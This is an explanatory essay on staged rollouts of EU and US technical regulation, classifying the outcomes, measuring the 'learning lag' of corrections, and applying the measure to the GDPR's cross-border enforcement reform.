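# What Staged Rollouts of Technical Regulation Show About How Fast Regulators Learn

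## What is a staged rollout, and how can one tell whether regulators learned from it?

A staged rollout brings a law or regulation into force in steps. Legislators seldom apply a large technical rule to everyone on the day they pass it. They set later dates for some duties, start with the biggest firms, or begin with a loose limit and tighten it. The European Union has done this with medical devices, vehicle emissions, carbon trading and finance, and is doing it again with the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024.

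Officials usually defend the delay by saying that firms and authorities need time to prepare, and that a gradual start lets the regulator find mistakes before everyone depends on the rule. The second claim is much harder to check than the first, because a rule can change for reasons unrelated to learning, and it can stay the same because it works.

### Forms of staging

Five forms are common, and many regimes combine them.

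- By date: different duties start on different days. The AI Act's bans on a few practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.
- By firm size: large firms go first. An EU directive on sustainability reporting began with a first wave of mostly large listed companies, banks and insurers, which had to report on the 2024 financial year.
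- By type of product: in 2023 the EU gave makers of the riskiest implants already on sale until the end of 2027 to obtain new certificates, and makers of many lower-risk devices until the end of 2028.
- By rising strictness: between 2000 and 2014 the EU lowered its limit on nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars from 0.50 to 0.08 grams per kilometre, in several steps.
- By pilot phase, a first stage that binds firms but that legislators mean from the start to replace: the EU's carbon market opened with a trial period from 2005 to 2007.

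A transition period, which is different from a staged rollout, is the time between a rule's adoption and the date from which it binds. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, had a transition period of about two years, from its adoption in April 2016 to 25 May 2018. In such a period, a regulator can learn mostly about readiness, such as whether the technical standards exist or whether enough certifiers have applied for a licence. It cannot observe whether the rule prevents harm, because nobody has to comply yet. Once a stage binds even a few firms, the regulator can study inspections, complaints, accident reports and fines, so any measure of how fast regulators learn should start from the first binding stage and not from adoption.

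A legislator can also phase in a rule without planning to study the results, or order a thorough study of a rule that starts all at once. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised to consider grace periods and gradual phase-in systematically in new proposals, to give businesses and national authorities time to adapt. It covered monitoring and evaluation clauses under a different heading.

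### Who may change a rule

How long a correction takes depends a lot on who has the power to make it. Only the Commission may propose most EU laws, including amendments to existing ones. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit, must then agree on the same text in up to three readings. According to the Council of the EU's public guide, *ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of these laws pass by the end of the first reading or the start of the second. Neither the Parliament nor the Council faces a deadline at first reading. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) put the average procedure in the 2019–2024 term at 17 months when the two sides agreed at first reading and 39 months when they needed a second.

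A law can let the Commission update technical details more quickly through delegated acts, which don't require a new law. These acts can amend or supplement only the law's non-essential parts. According to *Delegated acts*, an entry in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, usually within two months, or revoke the power.

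How quickly a detail can be corrected depends largely on where legislators first put it in the law. A correction to a test method can pass in months if the method is in an annex that the Commission may amend, but it needs the full legislative procedure if the method is among the essential provisions. The AI Act has parts of both kinds. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that the Commission may revise by delegated act the threshold and criteria for the general-purpose models that face extra duties, while a periodic review covers the Act as a whole. Firms may also follow harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, to be presumed compliant. Because standards bodies write these, a firm's practical duties can change while the law stays the same.

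In the United States, Congress passes statutes and federal agencies fill in the details with regulations. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and publishes a final rule. It must repeat these steps to amend or repeal the rule, as Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) explain in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, the agency must also address factual findings that contradict those behind the old rule and weigh the interests of those who relied on it. Congress can also overturn or amend a rule, and courts can strike one down.

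An agency may skip the public stage if it finds "good cause", which courts have read as an emergency exception. It can then issue an interim final rule, which is binding at once, and take comments afterwards. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count in which agencies never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules they had published since the early 1990s.

### Four outcomes

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched US programmes for planned adaptation, which they defined as a prior commitment to re-examine a rule combined with an organised effort to produce new evidence for that review. They excluded some programmes for "changing without learning", because agencies had altered or dropped rules without trying to find out how the rules had worked. They excluded others for "learning without changing", because agencies had studied their rules but made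 no evident attempt to adjust them. Adding success and mere postponement to these two kinds of failure gives four outcomes by which to judge any staged rule.

An evidence-based revision is a change to a rule's content that one can trace to evidence gathered since the rule was adopted. To qualify, the change must alter what firms have to do or which firms have to do it. There must also be evidence about how the rule works, produced after its adoption and before the proposal to change it. Finally, the official papers behind the change must rely on that evidence, and the change must go in the direction the evidence suggests. The US limits on airborne particles meet this test. They once covered all suspended particles, but after studies tied illness mainly to the smaller ones, regulators narrowed the limits to particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. An evidence-based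 revision does not require a prior promise of review, so it is easier to achieve than planned adaptation. The test is not foolproof, because officials can commission a study to justify a decision they have already made.

A deferral changes a rule's dates but not its requirements. One can identify it by comparing the rule's text before and after the change. In July 2025, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued an interim final rule extending deadlines in its standards for methane and other emissions from oil and gas sites, saying the existing dates were impracticable. A regulator may have good information behind a deferral, for instance that no laboratory has room to run the required tests. But that information is about readiness and doesn't show whether the tests are the right ones.

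A revision without new evidence is a change to a rule's content driven by politics, litigation or lobbying, with no new study of the rule's effects. A revision fits this description if the official record between the rule's adoption and the proposal to change it contains no such study. A clear example came in April 2025, when the US Department of Energy repealed a limit on the flow of water from multi-nozzle shower heads one week after a presidential order to do so. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that the department gave no explanation beyond compliance with the order. Such a revision may still turn out well, because the label describes only how regulators arrived at the change.

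Lock-in occurs when a regulator keeps an early design despite available evidence against it. The evidence must be public and come from a source the regulator had reason to take seriously, and the regulator must have had time to act on it. How much time is a matter of judgement, but one year after learning of a flaw is too short, and ten years is probably enough. Sunk costs are a likely cause, since firms that have paid to comply, and the officials who oversaw them, may not want to start again.

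One regime can show several of these outcomes, as the EU's sustainability reporting directive does. In 2025 the EU passed a "stop-the-clock" directive that deferred certain requirements, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ*. In February 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) limited the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a net turnover above €450 million. The original law had covered large companies that met any two of three criteria: 250 employees, a balance sheet of €25 million, and a turnover of €50 million, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*.

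That is a large change of content, but it is difficult to see as learning from the first stage. First-wave companies could not report on the 2024 financial year until 2025, and the Commission proposed the cut in February 2025, when there were hardly any reports to study. Legislators relied instead on a broad report about European competitiveness, which had called the reporting framework a major source of regulatory burden. The narrower scope therefore counts as a revision without new evidence. The reporting standards, which specify what companies must disclose, may end up in a different category. The same directive requires the Commission to revise them by delegated act and to consider companies' experience with the first set. If the Commission draws on the first wave's reports, the revision of the standards would be evidence-based.

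### The learning lag

The learning lag is the time from a rule's first binding stage to the date on which a correction applies. It splits into four intervals, and each ends on a date that one can look up:

1. from the first binding stage to official recognition of a problem, meaning the first public document in which the responsible authority, or a body with a formal role in reviewing the rule, acknowledges the flaw;
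2. from recognition to a formal proposal for a correction;
3. from proposal to adoption;
4. from adoption to application, when the corrected rule starts to bind.

For a delegated act, the proposal date is the day the Commission sends the act to Parliament and the Council, and the adoption date is the day their objection period ends.

In an invented example, the EU adopts a regulation on home storage batteries in March 2016. It requires every model to pass a fire test at 20 degrees Celsius, and it binds the largest makers from 1 January 2018 and the rest from 1 January 2020. Between those two dates, fire brigades report batteries burning in hot attics. In mid-2020 the Commission publishes an ex-post evaluation, a study of how the rule has worked since it took effect, and concedes that a test at room temperature misses the danger. A year later it proposes a test at 45 degrees.

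| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding stage to recognition | 1 January 2018 | 1 July 2020 | 30 months |
| Recognition to proposal | 1 July 2020 | 1 July 2021 | 12 months |
| Proposal to adoption | 1 July 2021 | 1 December 2022 | 17 months |
| Adoption to application | 1 December 2022 | 1 December 2023 | 12 months |
| Learning lag | 1 January 2018 | 1 December 2023 | 71 months |

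The correction takes just under six years, even though the legislators work at the average speed for a first-reading agreement. A second reading of average length would stretch the lag to 93 months. If the test temperature had been in an annex that delegated acts could amend, adoption would take about two months from the proposal, and the lag would fall to 56 months. But 42 months would still pass before anyone proposed a change, because a faster procedure does not speed up detection.

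Suppose also that in 2019 legislators had given the smaller makers an extra year. This deferral would not change the 71 months, because the flawed test would remain in force for everyone it already bound. A regime in lock-in has no end date, so its figure can only be a minimum, such as "at least eight years and still running".

The date of recognition is the weak point of the measure. Engineers or journalists may know of a flaw long before an authority admits it, so the first interval can reflect reluctance to admit the flaw as well as slow detection. Where outside evidence of the flaw has a clear date, that date is worth recording next to the official one.

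### Fast changes and unchanged rules

A short lag is a good sign only if the change was based on evidence. In the United States, an interim final rule can reduce the time from proposal to adoption and the time from adoption to application to zero, whether or not the agency has studied anything. In the EU, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) covers three sets of proposals that the Commission treated as urgent and prepared without impact assessments, its usual studies of a proposal's likely effects. One was the cut to sustainability reporting, on which the Commission's own departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that the procedural shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. Yet the reporting cut took only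 about 12 months from proposal to adoption, well under the average, so it would look like a success if speed were the only measure.

The Commission maintained that it had objective reasons to hurry. It has since promised to publish the supporting analysis for urgent proposals within three months of making them. The complainants replied that some urgent laws pass within months, so the analysis could arrive around the time of the vote or after it.

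Changes after a disaster are harder to classify. McCray and colleagues describe revisions that regulators are forced to make when a rule fails to prevent a visible disaster. The disaster is evidence, but whether the response counts as an evidence-based revision depends on whether somebody investigated the cause before the rule changed and whether the new text addresses that cause.

An unchanged rule is also ambiguous evidence. Reeve Bull's *Regulatory Trial and Error*, in The Regulatory Review, argues for regular review of old rules but adds that firms need some stability in order to plan, so frequent change has drawbacks. A regulator that seriously studies a rule, finds that it works and keeps it has learned something, even though there is no amendment to show it. For this reason, a rule that nobody has changed, and against which there is no evidence, belongs to none of the four outcomes.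 Unchanged rules are harder to judge when nobody has studied their effects. US highway safety officials did produce a series of reports on the effects of past rules, but staff whom McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no case in which the reports had led to a change in the rules. Whether that was lock-in depends on what the reports found, because a favourable finding would have been a good reason to leave a rule alone.

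## Why might phasing in a rule teach regulators, and why might it fix the first design?

Greenstone (2009) argues in *Toward a Culture of Persistent Regulatory Experimentation and Evaluation* that rules should start with small stages because regulators know least about a rule when they write it. Most US rules get a cost-benefit analysis only before they take effect, when analysts must rely on assumptions that nobody can yet check. In the 1970s, for example, opponents of the catalytic converter, which cleans car exhaust, claimed it would add as much as $300 to the cost of a car, but it added about $165. Carmakers also predicted that fuel economy would fall by up to 20%, but the first model with a converter got 13.5% better mileage than its predecessor.

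Agencies also misjudge how firms will respond. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026) cites a review of thirteen rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which found that firms complied with nearly 70% of them in ways the agency had not anticipated.

If such errors are common, applying the rule to a few firms early could be very valuable. But it also gives those firms, their inspectors and the officials in charge a reason to defend the first design.

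### What an early stage can teach

At its simplest, phasing in a rule teaches regulators what compliance costs, which duties firms misread, and where the bottlenecks are. *Regulatory Learning Through the Rulemaking Process*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the EPA lawyer Aditi Prabhu, describes many ordinary rules as informal pilots of this kind. For example, the EPA first required electronic reporting in its water pollution permit programme, which gave it feedback on the technology before it decided whether to extend the requirement to other programmes.

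Finding out whether a rule works is harder, because nobody can observe the same firm both with and without it. Greenstone prefers to launch a rule on a small scale and choose the covered firms or places at random, so that the uncovered ones show what would have happened otherwise. A small launch also lets a regulator try several versions at once and limits the damage if the rule fails. Where random choice is impossible, a numerical cut-off can help. In the early 1980s the EPA scored 690 hazardous waste sites from 0 to 100 for risk and put the 400 worst, those above 28.5, on its first cleanup list. Greenstone and a co-author compared house prices and other housing outcomes near sites just above and just below the line, reasoning that a site scoring 29 differs little from one scoring 28 except that it made the list.

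Few staged rollouts are this tidy. When large firms go first, any difference between covered and uncovered firms may reflect their size. Prabhu adds that firms can choose their side of a threshold. One study found that livestock operations just below a size limit were probably staying small to avoid the extra duties. Random selection risks lawsuits from firms that feel disadvantaged. The EPA once randomised car body shops, but only to decide which ones to offer workshops and site visits. The effect was statistically significant but very small, because most shops in both groups were already complying. Phase-ins add another problem because firms in the second wave know their turn is coming. If they start to comply early, the comparison understates the rule's effect.

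Agencies have to arrange to collect this evidence. A US agency needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more people the same questions, and reporting duties written into a rule raise its estimated cost, so agencies have a reason to leave them out. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, two scholars of environmental policy, have argued that rules should be "built to learn", with data collection, review and revision written in from the start. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of an International Risk Governance Council conference that Wiener helped to organise, uses the term "planned adaptive regulation" for much the same thing as McCray and colleagues' planned adaptation.

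Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, say a review can aim to check whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn about regulation more generally. They argue that US reviews have progressed slowly partly because these goals are mismatched with the institutions assigned to the work. An agency might be well placed to repair its own rule but badly placed to admit that the whole approach was mistaken. Greenstone would leave that judgment to an independent board with the power to repeal rules, and would let a rule lapse if the board missed its deadline for assessing it.

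### Keeping options open

Economists have a more general argument for going slowly. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the irreversible development of wild land. If people may later learn how valuable the land is undeveloped, leaving it alone for now has an extra value that a calculation ignoring future knowledge will miss. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

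In an invented example, a regulator can order filters that cost 60 and have no other use. The filters are equally likely to prevent harm worth 140 or to do nothing, so ordering them now gains 10 on average. If a year of study would settle which is true, the regulator could wait and buy the filters only if they work, gaining 80 half the time, or 40 on average. The difference of 30 is the quasi-option value. It comes entirely from the information, since a regulator that waited and learned nothing would still gain 10 on average. Waiting also gives up a year of protection if the filters work. If that protection is worth 14, the average loss is 7, so waiting is still the better choice.

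This reasoning does not fit phased rules neatly. In the example, the regulator learns through study alone, but much of what a regulator needs to know appears only when someone has to comply. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing for new technologies, and the distinction also applies to rules. A transition period allows only learning by waiting, whereas a first binding stage allows learning by doing and limits irreversible spending to a few firms. Neither kind of learning fully replaces the other, because some side effects become visible only with time. Binding half an industry for six months may reveal less about a slow-acting harm than binding a tenth of it for five years.

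Delaying a rule can also have irreversible effects if unregulated firms cause permanent damage. Arrow and Fisher's result favours restraining the developer, and the same logic supports a strict early rule that the regulator can relax later. Koh and Sanguanmoo in effect propose phasing in the technology instead of the rule. The regulator would cap how fast a firm may scale up and adjust the cap as information arrives. They prove that, in their model, such a cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately knows or wants.

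### Why the first design may stick

A firm in the first wave buys equipment, rewrites its procedures and trains staff for the rule as it stands. It cannot recover that money, and a new design means paying again. The firm may also have an advantage over rivals who have not yet learned the rule. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the IRGC conference that established firms tend to prefer existing rules because those rules shaped the market in which they succeeded. They also fear that reopening a rule will only tighten it.

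Other groups also come to depend on the first design. Certifiers hire people who know the current tests, laboratories buy machines to run them, and standards committees write documents that refer to them. According to Oye, officials are reluctant to give up rules they fought hard for, and they worry that a change will look arbitrary or cast doubt on the original justification. By the time the evidence comes in, the people who understood the first design as provisional may also have moved to other posts and been replaced by people who know only the text of the rule.

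Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the conference an example. Regulators once required makers of cast metal parts to add extra metal because nobody could be sure of a casting's quality. Engineers now understand casting well, but the extra margins, called casting factors, are still in place. Morgan worried that regulators would do the same to 3D-printed metal parts, where extra material would cancel much of the technique's benefit. The example shows that a precaution can outlast its reason, but not whether firms, officials or procedure kept it in place.

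### Ossification and its tests

Procedure alone might be enough to lock in a rule's first design. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that US agencies faced so many added procedures, required analyses and outside reviews that they were starting to look for ways around public rulemaking. Legal scholars call this ossification. McGarity blamed the courts above all. From the 1970s, judges gave agency decisions a "hard look", demanding detailed explanations and strong reasons for any departure from past decisions. Presidents added cost-benefit reviews, and Congress added other requirements. The demand to justify departures matters most here because correcting a rule means departing from an earlier decision.

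Lawyers largely accepted the ossification thesis before anyone had tested it at length. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected all 2,792 proposals on which the US Department of the Interior sought public comment from 1950 to 1990, and matched them to 2,718 final rules. They chose this department because its main agencies existed throughout the period, so they could compare the years before 1976 with the supposedly ossified years that followed.

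| Measure | Proposals up to 1975 | Proposals from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that became final rules | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |
| Of those, final within about 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Of those, final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |

Average yearly output also rose by more than 50% between the two periods. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification was mixed and fairly weak. In an earlier study of all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they even found signs that procedural constraints speed rules up, although the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages.

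The department issued more rules than before, but it took longer over each, and time is the most important measure for the learning lag, though. The delay also varied by type of rule. After 1974 the Fish and Wildlife Service, one of the department's agencies, finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, compared with slightly under 60% of its rules on endangered species. Those rules often depend on complex scientific evidence and can be politically charged, and the same is very often true of corrections to technical rules.

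Pierce (2014), who says he is not a neutral observer, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that the Interior study counts time only from the published proposal. Courts expect a proposal to be almost in final form, so much of the work comes earlier, and studies that include it put the total at six to eight years. Pierce also objected that most of Interior's rules were routine, while the ossification thesis concerns "economically significant" rules, those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. Yackee and Yackee accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that they could not observe proposals an agency never dared to make.

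The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Routine changes get through, and large contested ones are slow. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, which McGarity co-wrote, Wagner, West and colleagues (2017) counted 462 revisions to 183 rules at three agencies, and pressure from affected groups was among the causes. How much procedure delays a correction will therefore depend on what the correction touches and how much money is at stake.

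### Deadlines that firms expect to slip

Phasing in a rule may also teach firms whether the regulator keeps its deadlines. If past deadlines have moved, a firm may decide not to prepare for the next one. When enough firms do this, the regulator finds the industry unready and postpones again.

Suppose that preparing for a deadline costs a firm 10, which it would save if the regulator postponed, and that being unready costs it 25 if the deadline holds. Preparing is then worthwhile only if the firm thinks the deadline has more than a 40% chance of holding. Suppose also that the regulator will postpone if fewer than half the firms are ready, because enforcing the rule would leave shops without products. If all the firms expect the deadline to hold, they prepare and it does, but if they all doubt it, none of them prepares and the regulator postpones. Either result can occur with the same rule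 and costs, and one early postponement may be enough to move an industry from the first to the second.

This mechanism is a conjecture until the cases test it, but it has some support in theory. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a firm which knows its regulator cannot commit to a policy may speed up or hold back to influence what the regulator does next. An uncomfortable consequence is that slow procedure has a use, because a date that is hard to change is easier to believe. The law professor Aaron Nielson points out in *Optimal Ossification* that an agency must follow procedural requirements because a court or the White House's regulatory review office will enforce them. Ideally, a legislator would make the dates hard to move and the technical content easy to correct. Many laws do nearly the reverse, because postponing a date offends fewer people than rewriting a test.

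### An illustrative model

This model uses hypothetical figures to illustrate the trade-off between learning and sunk costs. Let *s* be the share of firms already complying with the first design. The chance of finding a better design is p(*s*) = *s*, because each additional firm adds evidence. Adopting the better design brings a gain of G = 100 but costs 150*s*, because every compliant firm must pay again. The expected net gain is therefore *s*(100 − 150*s*).

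When the rule first binds only a fifth of those regulated (*s* = 0.2), it produces little evidence, but switching designs would cost little. At 0.6, the regulator will probably find the better design, but the cost of switching would use up most of its value. The expected gain is highest, at just under 17, when *s* is one third. Beyond two thirds, switching costs more than it brings, so a sensible regulator would keep the inferior design. If the rule binds everyone on the first day, the regulator is certain to discover the better design but will never adopt it, so the first design is locked in even without lobbying or incompetence.

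Uncovered firms continue to cause harm during the first stage. Let *h* be the harm the whole industry would cause in that stage if no firm were covered. A first stage that covers only some firms then allows harm of *h*(1 − *s*).

| Share covered, *s* | Cost of switching | Expected gain | Net of harm, *h* = 10 | Net of harm, *h* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 14 | 6 | −10 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 16 | 10 | −2 |
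| 0.6 | 90 | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| 1.0 | 150 | 0 (no switch) | 0 | 0 |

With a harm of 10, the best first stage covers about 37% of firms. With a harm of 30, the regulator should cover every firm at once and accept the flawed design. The two policies are equally good when the harm, *h*, is about 27.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that evidence grows in proportion to coverage, but a few dozen well-chosen firms may provide most of the evidence. If p(*s*) is the square root of *s*, the best first stage shrinks to 22% of firms and the expected gain almost doubles, to 31. Switching could also cost less, because firms that know the first stage is temporary will avoid long-lived investments in it. If that halves the switching cost in the original model, the expected gain doubles to 33, with two thirds of firms covered. This lower switching cost is the main argument for a pilot phase that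 legislators openly intend to replace.

### Predictions

Each mechanism should leave a different trace in the record, in terms of the four outcomes and the intervals of the learning lag.

| Mechanism | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from early stages | Evidence-based revisions that draw on data from the first stage, in time to change what later firms must do | Changes that came before any first-stage data, or studies that led to nothing |
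| Sunk costs | Opposition to change from early compliers, corrections that become rarer as coverage grows, and exemptions for existing products | Large redesigns after most firms have complied |
| Slow procedure | Early recognition of a flaw, then a long wait; faster correction of details that delegated acts can reach | Details that stay wrong even though the regulator could change them quickly |
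| Expected delay | Repeated deferrals close to the deadline, with the content unchanged and readiness lower after each slip | High readiness despite earlier deferrals |

Sunk costs and slow procedure can both lock in a rule's first design, so the useful way to tell them apart is to look within a single regime. If the Commission can amend an annex in months but leaves a known flaw in it for years, slow procedure is a poor explanation. Sunk costs should also divide an industry, with firms that complied early defending the design and firms that haven't yet complied asking for a different one, whereas slow procedure would delay even a change that everybody wanted.

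Expected delay is the hardest to identify, because a real shortage of laboratories or certifiers also leaves firms unready and leads to a late deferral. The timing of firms' applications should help distinguish the two. Firms caught in a shortage will have applied early and waited in a queue, while firms betting on a postponement will have applied late or not at all, even where there was capacity to serve them.

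## Did the GDPR change in response to its early enforcement?

The EU adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016 and applied it to every organisation it covers at the same time, from 25 May 2018, which makes it a useful comparison for regimes with staggered start dates. The law gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to see what a company holds on them, and requires organisations to have a legal ground for using that data. Independent data protection authorities in each member state enforce it. Their heads sit on the European Data Protection Board, whose job is to keep enforcement consistent.

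In the two years before May 2018, as in other transition periods, regulators could learn mainly about readiness. They had no cases on which to try the new cross-border procedure. The Commission issued guidance in January 2018, according to the European Commission's *Reports on the application of the GDPR* (2024), and the Board's forerunner wrote ten sets of guidelines. Governments increased the authorities' combined staff by 42% and budgets by 49% between 2016 and 2019, according to the European Commission's *Data protection as a pillar of citizens’ empowerment* (2020).

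Much of the later delay came from differences between national rules of administrative procedure. Many of those differences already existed in 2016, so authorities could have found this weakness in advance by running a hypothetical complaint through the rules to see where it got stuck.

### How the one-stop-shop delays cases

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a company that handles data in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main establishment. If a woman in Austria complains about a social network whose EU headquarters are in Ireland, the Austrian authority passes the complaint to the Irish one, which leads the investigation and writes a draft decision. Authorities in the other affected countries can then raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", for instance to the size of the fine. If the authorities cannot agree, the Board settles the dispute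 with a binding decision.

Cases can stall at every step. The largest technology companies have their EU bases in Ireland and Luxembourg, so two authorities lead many of the most important cases. National laws differ on which complaints are admissible, whether the authority has a deadline, and when the company may present its side. Authorities also prefer to ask each other for help informally, which creates no deadline and no strict duty to answer. By November 2023 they had sent about 12,300 informal requests and almost 1,000 formal ones, and had begun only five joint operations, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

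Disagreements between authorities add more time. Authorities reported 289 formal objections to draft decisions, of which 101 came from Germany. They reached consensus on only 15% of the German objections but on all of the Polish ones. The Board had issued nine binding decisions on disputes, each requiring the lead authority to amend its draft. Some of the disputes that caused delay therefore also changed the result, and several of the nine decisions led to significant fines. A one-stop-shop that let the lead authority decide alone would have been faster, but the other authorities would have had no way to correct its decisions.

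### Cases, complaints and fines

Final decisions came slowly at first. Between May 2018 and the end of 2019, lead authorities submitted 141 draft decisions, of which 79 became final, about four a month. In July 2023 the European Commission (2023) counted 711 final decisions and more than 2,000 cases. In its second evaluation it counted 990 final decisions finding an infringement by 3 November 2023, out of almost 2,400 registered cases. A rise of 279 in four months suggests the two counts used different methods. Either count implies that the pace had risen to between 15 and 20 decisions a month, well before any change in the law.

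Subtracting 990 from 2,400 leaves about 1,400 cases without an infringement decision. The actual backlog was smaller, because some cases end in a settlement or with no infringement found.

Official figures on the length of cases mostly concern ordinary complaints. The median time from receipt to closure ranged from one month in Denmark to twelve months in the slowest country, with Ireland at three months. Authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, so these medians are a poor guide to how long a case against a multinational takes. Several authorities said they spent too much time on complaints they considered trivial, because the GDPR obliges them to handle every one.

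By the second evaluation, the authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion. Germany imposed the most fines, 2,106, but Ireland (€2.8 billion) and Luxembourg (€746 million) accounted for 84% of the total value. Ireland's authority increased its staff by 79% between 2020 and 2024, the largest rise in the EU. Even so, only five authorities said they had enough staff.

### The 2020 evaluation and what followed

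Article 97 of the GDPR requires the Commission to review the law, particularly international data transfers and cooperation between authorities. In its first evaluation, published on 24 June 2020, the Commission judged the law a success overall but found that cross-border cases needed more efficient and uniform handling. It also found that authorities seeking a common position had sometimes settled for the lowest common denominator. The European Commission's *Two years of the GDPR* (2020) called proposals to revise the law premature.

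Waiting made some sense because the most important cross-border decisions, many of them about big technology companies, were still pending. But the flaw also delayed the evidence needed to judge it, because the longer the procedure took, the fewer finished cases there were. Outsiders were less patient. In *On second anniversary of EU data protection law* (2020), the European consumer organisation BEUC had warned a month earlier about delays in important one-stop-shop cases.

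The Commission followed up on some issues quickly. In 2020 it said it was working on standard terms for contracts between companies and the firms that process data for them, and it adopted them in June 2021. The terms are voluntary, and the Commission could issue them without a new law. Small firms use them more than large ones, which tend to prefer their own clauses.

The correction to cross-border procedure took far longer. Parliament passed a resolution on the evaluation in March 2021, and in October 2022 the Board sent the Commission a list of procedural problems that it wanted EU law to solve. Later that month, 28 months after its 2020 evaluation, the Commission announced that it would act. It proposed a regulation on 4 July 2023 and cited the evaluation in the explanatory memorandum (European Commission, 2023).

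### Regulation (EU) 2025/2518

Parliament adopted its first position in April 2024, shortly before the European elections, and appointed a new lead negotiator that September. It reached a provisional deal with the Council on 16 June 2025 (European Parliament, *Further specifying procedural rules*). The two institutions adopted the regulation on 26 November 2025 (Pingen 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*). The regulation applies from 2 April 2027.

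The final text matches the problems that the Commission had listed in 2020 quite closely:

| Problem in the 2020 evaluation | Remedy in the 2025 regulation |
|---|---|
| Different criteria for admitting a complaint | Common criteria |
| Different time limits, or none | Deadlines for draft decisions, with extensions for complex cases |
| Different moments for hearing the parties | Common rules on the right to be heard |
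| Uneven information and involvement for complainants | Every complaint must end in a decision that someone can challenge |
| Different ways of handling complaints | An early resolution procedure, and a simpler procedure with a limit of 12 months |

Authorities will also work from a shared electronic file, and must try to agree on the scope of an investigation early, before their positions become fixed. The one-stop-shop remains, and the Commission said the regulation would not change companies' duties or individuals' rights.

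An evidence-based revision normally changes what firms have to do, whereas this regulation mainly changes what authorities have to do. It can still reasonably be counted as an evidence-based revision, because the flaw lay in the authorities' procedures. The Commission studied the GDPR after it took effect and relied on that study when it proposed the change, which goes in the direction the study suggested. The regulation may not work, however, since new deadlines do not give a short-staffed authority more investigators.

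The learning lag is long:

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding stage to recognition | 25 May 2018 | 24 June 2020 | 25 months |
| Recognition to proposal | 24 June 2020 | 4 July 2023 | 36 months |
| Proposal to adoption | 4 July 2023 | 26 November 2025 | 29 months |
| Adoption to application | 26 November 2025 | 2 April 2027 | 16 months |
| Learning lag | 25 May 2018 | 2 April 2027 | 106 months |

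That is eight years and ten months. Recognition could arguably be dated a few months earlier, because the Board had begun discussing these problems before June 2020, but the total would stay the same. Many people will wait longer, because the new rules cover only enforcement actions opened after 2 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Looking Forward to GDPR Enforcement*, and older cases continue under the old procedure. Even a simple case opened that month could run until April 2028 without missing its deadline.

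Slow procedure explains part of this. The legislators took 29 months, compared with an average of 17 for laws agreed at first reading. But the longest interval came before the proposal, when the Commission had no legislative steps to go through and spent most of the time deciding whether to act.

### Changes without an amendment

The legal text stayed the same, but its practical meaning changed. By November 2023 the Board had adopted 35 guidelines, which explain how authorities read the law, and 190 opinions on draft decisions and other matters. The Board can issue guidelines in response to experience faster than legislators can change a law. In 2022 it issued guidelines on the right of access, the right people use most often, and in February 2024 the authorities began a coordinated campaign to enforce that right.

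Companies and authorities both complained, however, that guidelines arrived too slowly, and companies found many of them long and theoretical. In 2020 the Commission called on the Board to write guidelines on scientific research, but four years later there were still none. The Board can write guidelines without legislation, so the EU's lawmaking procedure cannot explain the delay. The cause might be a shortage of staff or disagreement among the authorities, some of which ignore the Board's guidelines or publish national ones that conflict with them. Authorities in three countries, for example, took three different views of the legal ground for using patients' data in a clinical trial.

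Court rulings settled some of these disputes. The EU's Court of Justice gives about 30 rulings a year on data protection questions from national courts. It has clarified what counts as personal data, when a company may claim a legitimate interest in using it, and how authorities may set fines. In 2023 it held that people who ask for their data need not give a reason.

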